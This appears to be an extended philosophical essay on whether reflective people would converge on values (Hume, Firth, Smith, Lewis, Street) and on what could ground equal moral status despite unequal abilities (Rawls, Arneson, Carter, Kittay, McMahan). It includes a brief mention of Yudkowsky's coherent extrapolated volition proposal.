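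Hume noticed that people agree more in their words than in their judgements. Everyone praises elegance and condemns affectation, but critics who discuss a particular book find that they mean different things by these words. He thought the same was partly true of morals, because a word like "virtue" already implies praise. For example, Homer and the French writer Fénelon both admired prudence. But Homer's prudent Ulysses lies even when he gains nothing, while in Fénelon's epic Ulysses's son risks his life rather than lie.

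### Hume's good judges

Hume dealt with unequal ability by deferring to people who judge well. In a story he takes from *Don Quixote*, two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The two men had noticed something the others had missed, and their palates would have been just as good if nobody had found the key.

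According to Hume, a good judge of art has sound sense, notices fine details, is practiced, has compared many works and is free of prejudice. He thought that the principles of taste are nearly the same in everyone but that few people have all these qualities. He took the standard of taste to be the verdict such judges reach together.

Hume thought good judges could disagree without any of them being wrong. A man's favourite author might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some readers like comedy and others tragedy, and audiences prefer characters who live as they do. Hume called such preferences innocent and thought it pointless to look for a standard to decide between them. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* argues that the judges' joint verdict sets the standard because it includes these blameless differences, not because the judges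 converge. On that reading, the standard rules out some opinions as mistaken and leaves a range of acceptable ones.

Hume's account of taste looks like a promising model for values, although he did not extend his tolerance to morals. On this model, people who have thought badly about the clerk and his cousin could defer to those who have thought well, and any differences that remained among careful thinkers would be harmless. Hume thought readers should forgive an ancient poet for showing princesses who fetch water from a spring, but he could not enjoy heroes who lacked humanity. He thought someone confident of his moral standard was right not to relax it for any writer.

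Hume gives no rule for telling an innocent custom from a vice, and a Greek of Homer's time would have drawn the line elsewhere. Winegar (2011), in *Good Sense, Art, and Morality in Hume's 'Of the Standard of Taste'*, discusses a related complaint, that Hume asks a good judge to adopt the viewpoint of a work's intended audience and also to refuse to share its vicious sentiments. There is a practical reason to treat customs and vices differently, since two people can read different poets without conflict, but a clerk with one job to give has to disappoint somebody.

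### Ideal observers

The American philosopher Roderick Firth applied a similar idea to ethics in 1952. His ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine how everyone involved feels. The observer is also consistent, has no personal interests or attachments that could bias its judgment, and is otherwise a normal human being. On this theory, an act is wrong if any such observer would disapprove of it. Firth did not require the observer to know moral facts, because that would have made his definition of wrongness circular.

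Firth's theory could settle some disputes. An observer who vividly imagined a tethered bird's pain might condemn the Hopi children's game, wherever that observer had grown up. The clerk's choice is harder, because an observer could know exactly how much the cousin needs work and how disappointed the stranger would be, and still not know how much family should count. An observer with no attachments to anyone may also be badly placed to judge, since a critic could say that by requiring such an observer, Firth has already decided the case against the cousin.

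Richard Brandt, who had studied Hopi morality, objected in 1955 that two observers could have all of Firth's qualities and still react differently. Knowledge and impartiality do not remove every effect of temperament and upbringing, which vary among normal people. If ideal observers disagreed about the clerk, it would be false that they would all disapprove of hiring the cousin and false that they would all approve, so Firth's theory would not settle whether the hiring was wrong.

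Brandt had suggested another approach in *Hopi Ethics*, based on an idealised version of each speaker. On this view, a woman who calls an act wrong means that she would feel obliged not to do it if she were normal, impartial and fully informed. This approach always gives an answer, but a Hopi father and a white American could then give opposite answers about the birds without contradicting each other. Brandt later gave it up. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement (2022)* defends Firth's version because it lets people genuinely disagree. Everyone who argues about an act is arguing about how the same kind of observer would react to it. That is an advantage, but the question they share may still have no answer.

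### Would fully rational people want the same things?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that people have reasons for action only if all fully rational people would want the same things. A fully rational person, in his sense, has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, imagines the options properly, and has coherent desires. If such people wanted different things, each person's desires would depend on what they happened to want in the first place, which Smith thought too arbitrary to give anyone a reason to act. He was optimistic that they would agree, because moral arguments have often ended disputes that once looked hopeless.

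Differences in taste are an obvious problem for this view, since reasoning won't make everyone prefer beer to wine. Smith replied that preferences are part of a person's circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to visit a bar with good wine. He and a wine drinker then agree about what to do in each other's situation.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, accepts that this may work for tastes but points out that people do not treat all their preferences as tastes. He uses an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he ever came to like it. Gibbard also opposed cruelty, but he wanted not to be cruel even if he came to want to be, which makes his opposition an ideal rather than a taste. For Smith's rational people to converge, they would have to agree about which preferences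 are only tastes and share all their ideals, including personal ideals that have little to do with morality. For example, some people want to dress fashionably even at times when they don't care how they look, although they don't think everyone else should.

Sobel also argues that people can have reasons without convergence. If fully rational people wanted different things, Smith's theory would imply that nobody had a reason to avoid pain. But a man with his hand on a hot stove surely has a reason to move it, whatever other rational beings would want. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, was also pessimistic about convergence, and concluded that if there are reasons for action, Smith must be wrong either about what they are or in thinking they are the same for everyone.

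The historical evidence for convergence is weaker than it looks, because people have often come to agree for bad reasons. Sobel mentions arguments that relied on factual errors, on religious authority or on the silence of people who could not object. People who share words like "cruel" and "generous" also agree about a good deal before they start arguing. To support Smith, a historian would have to find cases in which people from very different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

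The abolition of slavery is one of the best candidates for agreement reached through reflection, but even here the evidence is mixed. Arguments persuaded many people in Britain and the northern United States, but an army ended slavery in the American South. The descendants of slave-owners can read the old arguments on both sides and almost never want slavery back. This is some evidence for Smith's view, though they also grew up in societies that had already banned slavery.

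Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, accepts that his original argument that fully reflective people would agree was "a failure". He imagines two excellent philosophers. One is a utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever produces the most welfare, and the other bases morality on principles that people could justify to one another. Each considers the other's arguments, finds grounds for rejecting them, and ends up with a coherent set of beliefs and desires, but they still disagree. To decide which of them started from credible premises, we would already have to know what is valuable, and we were supposed to learn that from their agreement.

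Smith also explains why agreement among human beings would not have been enough for him. If everyone alive wanted only pleasure, they might all agree after reflection, but people could have been different and agreed about something else. He therefore needed every possible rational being to converge. Smith accepts Sarah McGrath's point that some forms of moral realism do not require convergence, since a moral truth could exist even if some ideally rational people failed to recognise it. Those forms of realism are compatible with lasting disagreement, but their defenders cannot use convergence to explain how anyone knows which values are valid.

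### Values for a population

David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted in 1999), proposed a definition of value that still works if people do not all come to agree. Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, in which we imagine it as fully as we can. Lewis took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so an addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it.

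On Lewis's theory, something may be a value only for a particular population, because his definition depends on who "we" are. If all human beings would value kindness after fully imagining it, kindness is a value for humanity. If only half would, it is a value for that half but not for humanity as a whole.

People who would agree after full reflection need not share a country or a culture. Most of the variation in people's priorities is within countries, so those who would agree with a given Norwegian could live all over the world, and her next-door neighbour might not be one of them. If she and her neighbour each use "valuable" to mean valuable for people like themselves, they may not contradict each other when they argue, which is the same difficulty that relativists have.

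Lewis was uneasy about how much his theory makes values depend on what people happen to be like. He denied it implied that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but conceded that it came "too close for comfort". *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) reports that Lewis called his view "subjectivism with bells and whistles", and that he thought utilitarianism and other universalistic systems betrayed people's affections for those close to them. A utilitarian would reject that judgement, and Lewis and the utilitarian might both be well informed and consistent. If they would still disagree under ideal conditions, then on Lewis's theory they belong to different populations, and neither is mistaken about what is valuable for their own population.

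### How correcting a mistake can create a disagreement

Whether better information brings people closer together depends partly on how much weight they give to different values. Suppose Ruth and Daniel are judging the clerk who must choose between his cousin and a stranger who is better at the job. They score each option from 0 to 10 for fairness and for loyalty, multiply each score by the weight they give that value, and add the results. Ruth gives fairness a weight of 0.7 and loyalty 0.3, while Daniel gives fairness 0.4 and loyalty 0.6.

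| Option | Fairness | Loyalty | Ruth's total | Daniel's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hire the stranger | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| B: hire the cousin | 4 | 7 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| B, with its fairness mistaken for 9 | 9 | 7 | 8.4 | 7.8 |

At first, Ruth and Daniel both wrongly believe that the stranger has already found other work, so they think it fair to hire the cousin and give B a 9 for fairness. Both prefer B. Then they learn that the stranger is still unemployed and lower the score to 4. Ruth switches to A but Daniel still prefers B, so correcting their shared mistake has made them disagree.

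With the correct scores, people who give fairness a weight above 5/9 (about .56) prefer A, and those who give it less prefer B. With the mistaken score, B was better for both fairness and loyalty, so people would have chosen it whatever weights they used.

Correcting factual mistakes can also bring people to agree. Suppose Ruth and Daniel learned that the cousin did not want the job and would be glad to see the stranger get it. If that raised A's loyalty score to 7, A would be fairer than B and equally loyal, so both would choose A. Facts settle a dispute most easily when they show that one option is at least as good in every way that matters to anyone involved. To agree in other cases, people must also weigh these considerations similarly.

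Real people rarely give their values exact weights, and they may not be able to measure loyalty and fairness on the same scale. But the example shows why the requirements in Firth's and Smith's theories may not be enough to bring people to agreement. Ruth and Daniel could both know all the facts, be consistent, and still disagree. Reflection might change their weights, though. Daniel might care less about loyalty after thinking about how often people with powerful relatives get jobs they can't do, or more after thinking about who will look after him when he is old.

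Experiments with group discussion give a little evidence about whether reflection brings people closer to agreement. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss policy with balanced briefing materials. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. But when David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie arranged discussions among like-minded people in two Colorado cities, the liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups became more conservative. The effect of discussion therefore seems to depend on whom people talk to. Neither experiment came close to full reflection, and all the participants lived in the same country.

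In 2004 Yudkowsky, who argued that human minds share one basic design, proposed that a very powerful artificial intelligence should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted, so how much it could do for people depends on how far they would converge. If Ruth and Daniel are typical, it might find fewer shared wishes after correcting people's mistakes than before. It may also be impossible for one mind to know what every kind of life is like from the inside, since a person who knows everything can't fully appreciate a life of contented ignorance. Sobel raised objections of this kind to theories of well-being in 1994, and *Against Utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong,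 asks whether they also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal.

### Who counts as a competent judge?

If everyone's reflection counts equally, a universalist has to persuade people who reason badly or care about nobody. The task is easier if only competent judges have to agree, but then someone has to decide who is competent. Hume thought that competence was a question of fact, and that people who disagree about whether a particular critic has good sense or is free of prejudice can settle it with evidence.

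Critics accuse Hume of reasoning in a circle because he defines good art by the approval of true judges, and true judges by their ability to recognise good art. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that Hume has a way to identify good art without consulting the judges. One possible test in Hume's essay is lasting admiration. Homer pleased audiences in ancient Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, so a critic who finds him worthless would need to justify that judgment.

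Lasting approval is a much worse test of moral judgement. For thousands of years, people in many societies approved of slavery and of husbands' power over their wives. Ethics also has no obvious equivalent of the key in the barrel. Smith ran into this difficulty when he tried to disqualify reasoners who were guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He later admitted that he could not define these faults without assuming which conclusions good reasoners would reach.

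The difficulty is smaller for judgements about facts. Some defenders of slavery predicted that freed people would be unable to support themselves, and events proved them wrong. An economist or a doctor can know better than most people what a policy will do. In the clerk's case, someone who knew the labour market well could have told Ruth and Daniel that the stranger was still out of work. It is much less clear what expertise would show that fairness deserves a weight of .7 rather than .4. Unequal ability is therefore a better reason for deferring to others about what an act involves than about how much each value matters. These two questions cannot always be separated, because working out how fair an act is requires moral judgement as well as information.

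Psychopaths are a hard case for any theory that relies on competent judges. Excluding them for reaching the wrong moral conclusions would be circular. A better reason would be that they lack some ability that good judgement needs. We don't let a colour-blind man decide whether two jerseys match, because other people can see differences that he can't, and a machine that measures light can confirm those differences. But psychopaths mainly lack concern for others, and treating concern as part of competence assumes that other people's welfare matters.

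Some philosophers make that assumption openly. Campbell (2018) defines moral value by the responses of a spectator who is informed, rational and benevolent, so his theory can exclude psychopaths on principle. But the definition gives a psychopath no reason to care what a benevolent spectator thinks. Heidi Maibom (2005) suggested another reason for excluding psychopaths, that they often reason badly about their own goals as well. Many are reckless and fail to plan, even when they themselves suffer for it. This reason is not circular, but it doesn't apply to a callous man who manages his own affairs carefully.

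Excluding psychopaths as judges of value would not settle whether values give them reasons to act. On Lewis's theory, kindness could be a value for everyone else and still give a psychopath no reason to be kind.

Deference to good judges can also be used to justify letting them rule. In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed giving extra votes to university graduates and people in skilled occupations, partly because he thought their opinions deserved more weight. The philosopher David Estlund objects that someone can be right without having authority over other people. A doctor knows better than her neighbour what he ought to eat, but that does not give her the right to control his diet. Estlund also doubts that educated voters would govern better, because they are not a random sample of the population and may share undetected prejudices.

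Hume's own essay supports that worry. Anyone picking competent judges in 1757 would surely have picked Hume. He warned that people call whatever differs from their own taste barbarous, and he required a good judge to set aside the customs of his own age and country. Yet he dismissed the Koran as a "wild and absurd performance" and assumed that a crude painting would fill a "peasant or Indian" with admiration.

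Hume, however, had in mind that good judges would influence others by persuasion. He observed that many people with only a faint sense of beauty can enjoy a fine passage once someone points it out. Deferring to judges who show people what they have missed doesn't require obedience, because people still decide for themselves. But persuasion leaves out those who cannot follow the argument. Their protection has to depend on something other than their skill as judges, such as meeting a threshold of moral status.

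### Does acting commit a person to valuing others?

Some philosophers try to avoid the problem of choosing judges by starting from something all judges share. Everyone who reflects or argues is an agent, meaning someone who acts for purposes. If being an agent commits people to certain values, those values would hold for everyone who could ask about them, however much people differed in other ways. Alan Gewirth gave a detailed argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978).

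1. A person who acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good, at least by their own standards.
2. Nobody can achieve purposes without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so every agent must regard these as necessary goods.
3. So every agent must claim a right to freedom and well-being.
4. An agent's basis for this claim is simply that they have purposes.
5. So every agent must accept that all other agents have the same right.

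The third step is the weakest. A burglar needs the owner of the house to stay asleep, but he does not have to think the owner has a duty to sleep. Similarly, I can need freedom and be determined to keep it without believing that anyone owes it to me. If so, the rest of the argument shows only that every agent has reason to want their own freedom, which a tyrant could accept.

Gewirth's principle would also protect people with different abilities unequally, though it would be valid for every agent. He held that those who can't fully act for purposes, such as young children and people with severe mental disabilities, have these rights in proportion to how close they come to being full agents.

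Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starts from people's ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, a person needs some idea of who she is, such as a mother or a teacher, that makes some acts worth doing. She could give up any of these roles, but because she reflects, she would still need some idea of who she is. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values anything must value her own humanity, since that is what makes her roles matter to her. Korsgaard also argues that reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so a person who values her own humanity must value other people's too.

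Many critics do not accept this last step, which takes Korsgaard from self-respect to morality. A selfish man can understand that his neighbour's headache gives the neighbour a reason to take an aspirin. He shares this reason in the sense that he can recognise it and talk about it, but it does not follow that he himself has a reason to fetch the aspirin.

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that reasons depend on what people value, and that valuing something commits a person to the means it requires. In papers from 2008 onwards, she argues that being an agent does not commit anyone to any particular values. An intelligent ant, for example, could value only its colony and regard its own life as a tool. It would still have purposes and make plans, and it would not be reasoning badly. Street thinks that what people have reason to do comes from the values they start with, which depend on evolution,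 culture and accident.

Street accepts the unpleasant consequence that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torturing people above everything else, and had made no factual mistake, would have reason to torture them. She points out that such a man would be very unlike any real person, since real people who enjoy cruelty nearly always value other things that conflict with it. She is probably right, but her view makes most people's reasons to be kind depend on what human beings are generally like. Her theory allows wide agreement among actual people but rules out values that hold for every possible agent.

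Smith now defends a limited kind of convergence with an argument from agency. He ranks agents by how reliably they do what they have most reason to do. Even a clever, well-informed agent can fail if his later self ruins his earlier plans or other people get in his way. Smith argues that agents would be more reliable if they all wanted everyone to have the abilities needed to pursue their aims, and all wanted not to interfere with anyone. He concludes that an ideal agent must have both desires, so everyone has reason to help others and not to interfere with them.

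Smith's argument includes people with limited abilities more easily than Gewirth's does. Smith counts infants, kangaroos and sharks as agents because they act on desires, but he thinks only beings who can understand criticism of their actions have reasons to do what they ought to do. So a man with a severe intellectual disability might have no duties, and others might still have reason to help him.

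Street could reply that reliability is one more thing an agent may or may not value. A dictator could also protect his plans by dominating everyone else. Smith answers that domination is fragile, because it fails once others are strong enough to resist. That should worry many dictators, but one who is secure until he dies seems to have little to fear. Smith's ideal agents also live among other ideal agents, and it is not obvious that a real person should treat people who may cheat him the way ideal agents treat each other. Smith does not claim to have shown that his is the best account of an ideal agent.

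Even if the argument works, it leaves most priorities open. Smith says people have reasons to help, reasons not to interfere, and otherwise reasons to do whatever they want. He admits that his argument gives little guidance on how to weigh these. He no longer thinks rational people must want the same things beyond what morality requires. He expects that people will need to agree on social rules to make the moral reasons more definite. Ruth and Daniel might both accept that the clerk should help people and not interfere with them, but they would still need a rule about whether he may hire his cousin.

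## If people's abilities are unequal, what could make them equal in moral status?

Someone who reasons badly may be a poor judge of what matters, but most people think that person's life matters as much as anyone else's. Philosophers treat this as a claim about moral status. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others can have duties towards it. A bicycle has none, so stealing one wrongs only its owner. Basic equality, the view that all people have the same moral status, allows large differences in wealth, praise and power. But it rules out giving anyone's pain less weight, or anyone weaker rights, on the grounds that they are a lesser kind of person.

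Basic equality is the last of four claims that look plausible separately but can't all be true.

1. People's moral status rests on some ability, such as the ability to reason or to act on moral principles.
2. People have this ability to different degrees.
3. If status rests on an ability, those who have more of the ability have a higher status.
4. All people have the same moral status.

In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, Arneson (1999) calls this conflict the Singer Problem, after the philosopher Peter Singer. People often justify ranking humans above animals by pointing to human intelligence. Singer noticed that, by the same argument, some humans rank above others. Some animals would also rank above some humans, since a grown dog is more rational than a week-old baby, as Jeremy Bentham had remarked. Every theory of moral status has to give up at least one of the four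 claims.

| Claim given up | What replaces it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Status rests on an ability | Status rests on needs, interests, relationships or a shared commitment | Explaining why all people, and perhaps only people, have equal status |
| People have the ability to different degrees | The ability is all-or-nothing | Finding an all-or-nothing ability that matters enough |
| More ability brings higher status | Everyone above a threshold has the same status | Explaining why differences above the threshold don't count |
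| All people have the same status | Some people have a higher status than others | Accepting that some people's lives count for less |

### Points inside a circle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave up the third claim. He compared people to points inside a circle. One point may be at the centre and another near the edge, but neither is more inside the circle. Rawls called being inside the circle a range property, meaning that everything within certain limits has it equally, although the underlying measurement, here a point's position, varies.

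Rawls thought moral personality is a range property too. A moral person can form an idea of a good life and has a sense of justice, at least to some minimum degree. Anyone who reaches that minimum has a full claim to justice, and having an unusually fine sense of justice doesn't make the claim greater. Philosophers widely regard range properties as one of the most promising defences of equality, according to *Contingency, arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality* (Floris, 2023).

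Arneson accepts that range properties exist but asks why moral status should depend on one. Suppose someone claimed that height determines status and that everyone over six feet tall is a first-class citizen. If being taller is better, a man of six feet six should outrank a man of six feet one. Rawls gives no reason why the sense of justice should work differently, and he never says what the minimum is.

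Suppose we could measure the sense of justice from 0 to 100 and put the threshold at 20. A being that scores 19 is not a person in Rawls's sense, while beings that score 21 and 95 are both persons with the same status. A difference of two points can therefore change a being's status when a difference of 74 points does not. Replacing the threshold with a wide grey area would make the change around 20 less abrupt, but it would not explain why the 74-point difference has no effect on status.

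Jeremy Waldron, who defended range properties in *One Another's Equals* (2017), gives a geographical example. Stirling is in the middle of Scotland and Gretna is just over the border from England, but both are equally in Scotland. For a judge deciding whether Scottish law applies, the distance to the border is irrelevant, because the Scottish courts have authority up to the border and no further. Waldron needs a similar explanation of why differences in ability don't affect people's moral status. He thinks several abilities matter together, including reasoning, love and moral choice, and that we should consider them over a whole life. This makes it harder to rank people on a single scale, but someone could still have less of every ability than his neighbour.

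*The problem of equal moral status* questions the assumption behind Arneson's demand for an explanation, which is that if a valuable property calls for some response, more of the property always calls for more of the response. For example, we owe people honest answers partly because they can understand what we tell them, but we don't owe more honesty to those who understand faster. So the third claim is not true of every ability and every kind of response. But Arneson can reply that most defenders of a threshold already think differences in ability matter below it, since they give a dolphin more weight than a mouse. They still have to explain why such differences stop mattering at the threshold.

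### Refusing to look

The political philosopher Ian Carter offered an explanation in 2011. He argued that once people have reached the minimum, respecting them as agents involves refusing to assess how well they reason and choose. He calls this opacity respect because we do not try to see inside the person. An official shows this respect when he checks a voter's name and hands her a ballot paper. If he first asked her to explain inflation, he would insult her even if she answered well.

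Carter's account explains why ranking citizens by intelligence would be degrading even if the tests were accurate. It is less clear that the account explains what makes people equals, because differences in ability remain even when we ignore them.

Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, agrees that the underlying differences exist, but says we can have moral reasons to attend only to the range property. He adds that people construct moral and political status, and that they should base it on the range property, not directly on the underlying abilities. This is a reasonable account of citizenship. But a believer in hierarchy would construct status differently, so Carter has to explain why his way is right. If he appeals to the dignity of agents, Arneson can ask why better agents don't have more dignity.

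### How much can a threshold change?

Many defenders of thresholds say that the boundary between persons and other beings is vague, like the boundary between bald and not bald, and that this is harmless. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (November 2025) argues that the problem is arbitrariness, which is worse than vagueness. A threshold is vague if there are borderline cases that no further information would settle. It is arbitrary if nobody can justify putting it at one level rather than a slightly different one. We could deal with a vague threshold cautiously by treating borderline beings as persons, but caution does not fix an arbitrary threshold, because the defect is in the theory itself.

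The paper illustrates this with an ability scale that has a threshold at 5. On the usual view, a being at level 4 might have a status of 4 and a being at level 6 a status of 10. If nobody can say why the threshold is at 5 rather than 4 or 7, such a large jump is unjustified. The paper therefore proposes that status should rise only moderately at the threshold, and that large differences in status require large differences in ability.

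This is uncomfortable for anyone who believes both that all people are equal and that they rank far above animals. Suppose the being at level 6 now has a status of 5, only a little above its neighbour just below the threshold. If all persons are equal, a genius also has a status of 5. People can rank far above creatures just below the threshold only if the most able people also rank above the least able. The paper concludes that we should keep human equality and give up the belief that persons are superior to other animals.

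Moral status is supposed to depend on what a being is like, so convenience cannot justify a large jump in it. This answers the objection that people often draw arbitrary lines with large consequences. In many countries, for example, an eighteen-year-old can vote and a seventeen-year-old cannot, though nobody thinks judgement improves greatly on a birthday. Legislators set a voting age because testing every teenager would be expensive and open to abuse. The paper's argument is strong against egalitarians who base moral status on a measured ability, but it does not affect those who base it on something else.

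### Abilities that do not come in degrees

If moral status depends on an ability that people either have or lack, everyone who has the ability has equal status. Immanuel Kant is the most famous defender of a view like this. He wrote that he had once despised ignorant people and that reading Rousseau had corrected him. He came to think that all people, farmhands and professors alike, have dignity because they can set their own goals, however humble, and govern their choices by the moral law.

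Arneson doubts that the bare ability to set goals is important enough to give anyone a high moral status. He imagines a being that makes three decisions in its life, one per decade, each time choosing to have lunch. It can set goals, but few people would consider it their moral equal. Moral status seems to depend on the ability to set sensible goals after considering the reasons for and against them, and people differ in that ability. They also differ in how well they can follow their conscience, and even in how hard they can try.

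Harry Frankfurt's account of persons faces a similar objection. Frankfurt thought that persons, unlike other animals, have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. A smoker has such a desire if he wants his wish to quit to overcome his craving. Arneson imagines a deer that, while in heat, briefly feels revulsion at its ordinary desire to graze and wants that desire to stop. The deer meets Frankfurt's definition of a person but does not seem to deserve a much higher status than other deer.

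Lipshitz's *Binary Properties as the Basis of Equality* discusses a more general complaint. Some sceptics think a defence of equality needs a property that could vary between people but happens not to. Two married men, for example, are equally married only in the trivial sense that both are married. This complaint is weaker than Arneson's, because if being a person were like being married, nobody could be more of a person than anyone else, and an egalitarian would need nothing further. But the abilities philosophers suggest as a basis for equality, unlike marriage, seem to come in degrees.

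### Needs, interests and status without ability

The first claim on the list, that status rests on an ability, may be the one to drop. In *The Idea of Equality* (1962), Bernard Williams denied that the demand for equality depends on people being equally talented or virtuous. According to *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, he thought all men are equal only in being men, but that this is worth saying because it reminds us of things that matter morally. People feel pain and affection, suffer when they lose what they love, and want to respect themselves. Williams thought political arrangements often ignore these facts about some groups.

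Williams also thought that respecting someone means trying to see their life from their own point of view. An engineer may see a man who has spent years on a useless machine as a failed inventor, but respecting him means also seeing that he cared about building it. We can make this effort for people of any ability. Williams shows that overlooking anyone's suffering is a mistake, but not that everyone's suffering should count the same, because people differ in how much they feel as well as in how well they think.

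In *All Animals are Equal*, Singer treats equality as a rule about how to act. If equality depended on people actually being equal, he says, we would have to stop demanding it. He thinks relying on the equality of races and sexes is no safer, because individuals still differ. Someone could reject racism and still propose that the interests of everyone with an IQ below 100 should count for less. Singer's principle rules this out by giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. If two people have equally painful toothaches, their intelligence shouldn't affect which one a dentist treats first.

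Singer's principle also covers animals. If a rat's toothache is slightly worse than a child's, the principle favours treating the rat, other things being equal. Many people would reject the principle for that reason alone. Singer thinks common sense is a poor guide here, and he can add that the child usually has more at stake, since toothache may keep her from learning to read.

That addition brings inequality back. Arneson points out that if a child's interests are richer than a rat's because she can do more, a genius may have richer interests than an ordinary person. The size of the inequality depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure matters, a labourer and a physicist may have much the same at stake, but if great intellectual achievements matter far more than anything else, the physicist's interests will usually outweigh the labourer's. Singer's principle gives equal weight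 to interests, so it guarantees people equal consideration only when their interests are equal.

In *Humanity without Dignity* (2017), Andrea Sangiovanni starts by asking when and why it is wrong to treat people as inferiors. He answers that it is often a form of cruelty. Slavery, segregation and public humiliation attack people's ability to develop and keep a sense of who they are. We can see that this is wrong without finding anything that people have equally.

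People object to slavery more confidently than they accept any theory of dignity, which is good evidence for Sangiovanni's view. But his view still depends partly on traits that vary. Some people keep their self-respect under treatment that would destroy others, and a man with a very severe cognitive disability may have little sense of self to attack. Sangiovanni could say that cruelty is seriously wrong in all these cases, but he would still have to explain why it is equally wrong, or admit that equality was never the main point.

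Anne Phillips goes further in *Unconditional Equals* (2021). She thinks the search for a justifying property is dangerous, since any property sets a condition that someone can fail to meet. Men once denied women equality on the grounds that they were not rational enough, and colonial governments did the same to the people they ruled. In her view, people are equals because they claim equality and commit to treating others as equals, and they don't have to earn it by resembling one another.

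*Constructing Moral Equality* makes the related proposal that moral equality is part of a status people confer on one another, in some ways like citizenship. A country can give all citizens the same rights without finding anything they have in equal amounts.

Phillips is right that tests of rationality have a terrible record, but that doesn't show that every criterion must be dishonest or badly wrong, as most of those tests were. Both views have trouble with people who refuse to make the commitment or confer the status. A slave-owner who has made no commitment to his slaves still does wrong when he whips them. If this is wrong because they can suffer and have lives of their own, then the commitment rests on facts about people. Those facts can explain why everyone counts, but Phillips still needs the commitment to explain why everyone counts equally.

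### People with severe cognitive disabilities

About one person in a thousand has a severe or profound intellectual disability, and some of them will never reach any threshold of reasoning or moral choice set high enough to exclude dogs and chimpanzees. Rawls said that people who permanently lack moral personality might present a difficulty, but he set the question aside. Jeff McMahan and Eva Kittay have argued about it directly.

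McMahan thinks that moral status depends on a being's own psychological capacities, not on its species or relationships. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he proposed that all those above a threshold of such capacities have the same claim not to be killed. Below the threshold, the seriousness of killing depends largely on how much the individual loses by dying. He concluded that people with the most severe cognitive disabilities have a lower status than most of us believe, and that animals with similar capacities have a higher one. Relatives may have special reasons to care for a disabled person, but strangers do not have these reasons just because they belong to the same species.

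Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, objects that philosophers describe people like Sesha without knowing them. A list of the abilities Sesha lacks leaves out her love of music and her obvious affection for the people around her. In *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005), Kittay also rejects the idea that a person's status depends only on their own capacities. She argues that every human being is "some mother's child", who survived because somebody took care of them, and that being a person consists partly in having a place among such relationships.

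McMahan can grant that parents should put their own child first and still deny that strangers can conclude anything from this about the child's moral status. Kittay replies that parents' duties create duties for other people, because parents cannot care for a child properly if everyone else is free to treat the child as unimportant. A mother needs doctors to take her daughter's pain seriously, and she needs somebody to look after her daughter after her own death.

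This reply shows that a family's relationships matter to strangers. But strangers also have some reason to respect a family's love for a dog, and Kittay wants Sesha to have much more protection than that love gives the dog. Relationships also seem to be the wrong explanation for why some people should be protected. A disabled orphan whose carers all hate her has no less right to protection than Sesha. Kittay can say that somebody must once have cared for the orphan, but her present suffering seems a better reason to help her than a relationship that ended years ago.

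Basing moral status on species would include every human. Yet Arneson doubts that belonging to the same species could create a duty to favour one's own kind. He imagines a Martian who could save either ten ordinary humans or one Martian with dementia, and who would prefer to save the humans. It would be strange to tell the Martian that morality forbids saving them.

Another possibility is to count abilities that someone could have had. According to *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (Ouyang, 2024), Shelly Kagan includes these when he ranks beings by their psychological capacities. On this view, a man who would have become a teacher if his brain had received enough oxygen at birth has a higher status than a dog with the same abilities. It is harder to say what a child who has had a genetic condition since conception could have been. David Hull pointed out that a chimpanzee could also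 have spoken if its brain had developed differently.

McMahan and Arneson also disagree about how much help society owes disabled people above the threshold. Many egalitarians accept what Derek Parfit called the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. McMahan thought this would give too much priority to people with severe disabilities. In a 1996 essay, he argued that we should judge misfortune by the gap between how well someone's life goes and how well it could have gone given their natural abilities. On this view, a rhinoceros's inability to enjoy opera is not a misfortune. But if Bertrand Russell had suffered a brain injury that left him with severe cognitive disabilities, he would have been more unfortunate than someone who had them from conception.

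Arneson tests this idea on three young adults. In the table, the numbers are invented but the people are his.

| Person | Expected well-being | Best possible given natural abilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, with little intelligence or charm | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Poor, but intelligent and charming | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| Rich and once brilliant, but now ordinary after an accident | 70 | 95 | 25 |

On McMahan's measure the third person is the most unfortunate, so justice could require taxing the other two to help her, even though the first person's life will go much worse than hers. This objection is convincing because a low natural potential is itself bad luck. But it concerns how benefits are distributed among persons. Arneson agrees with McMahan that some human beings fall below the threshold of personhood, and he finds it implausible that helping them is more urgent than helping a normal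 person.

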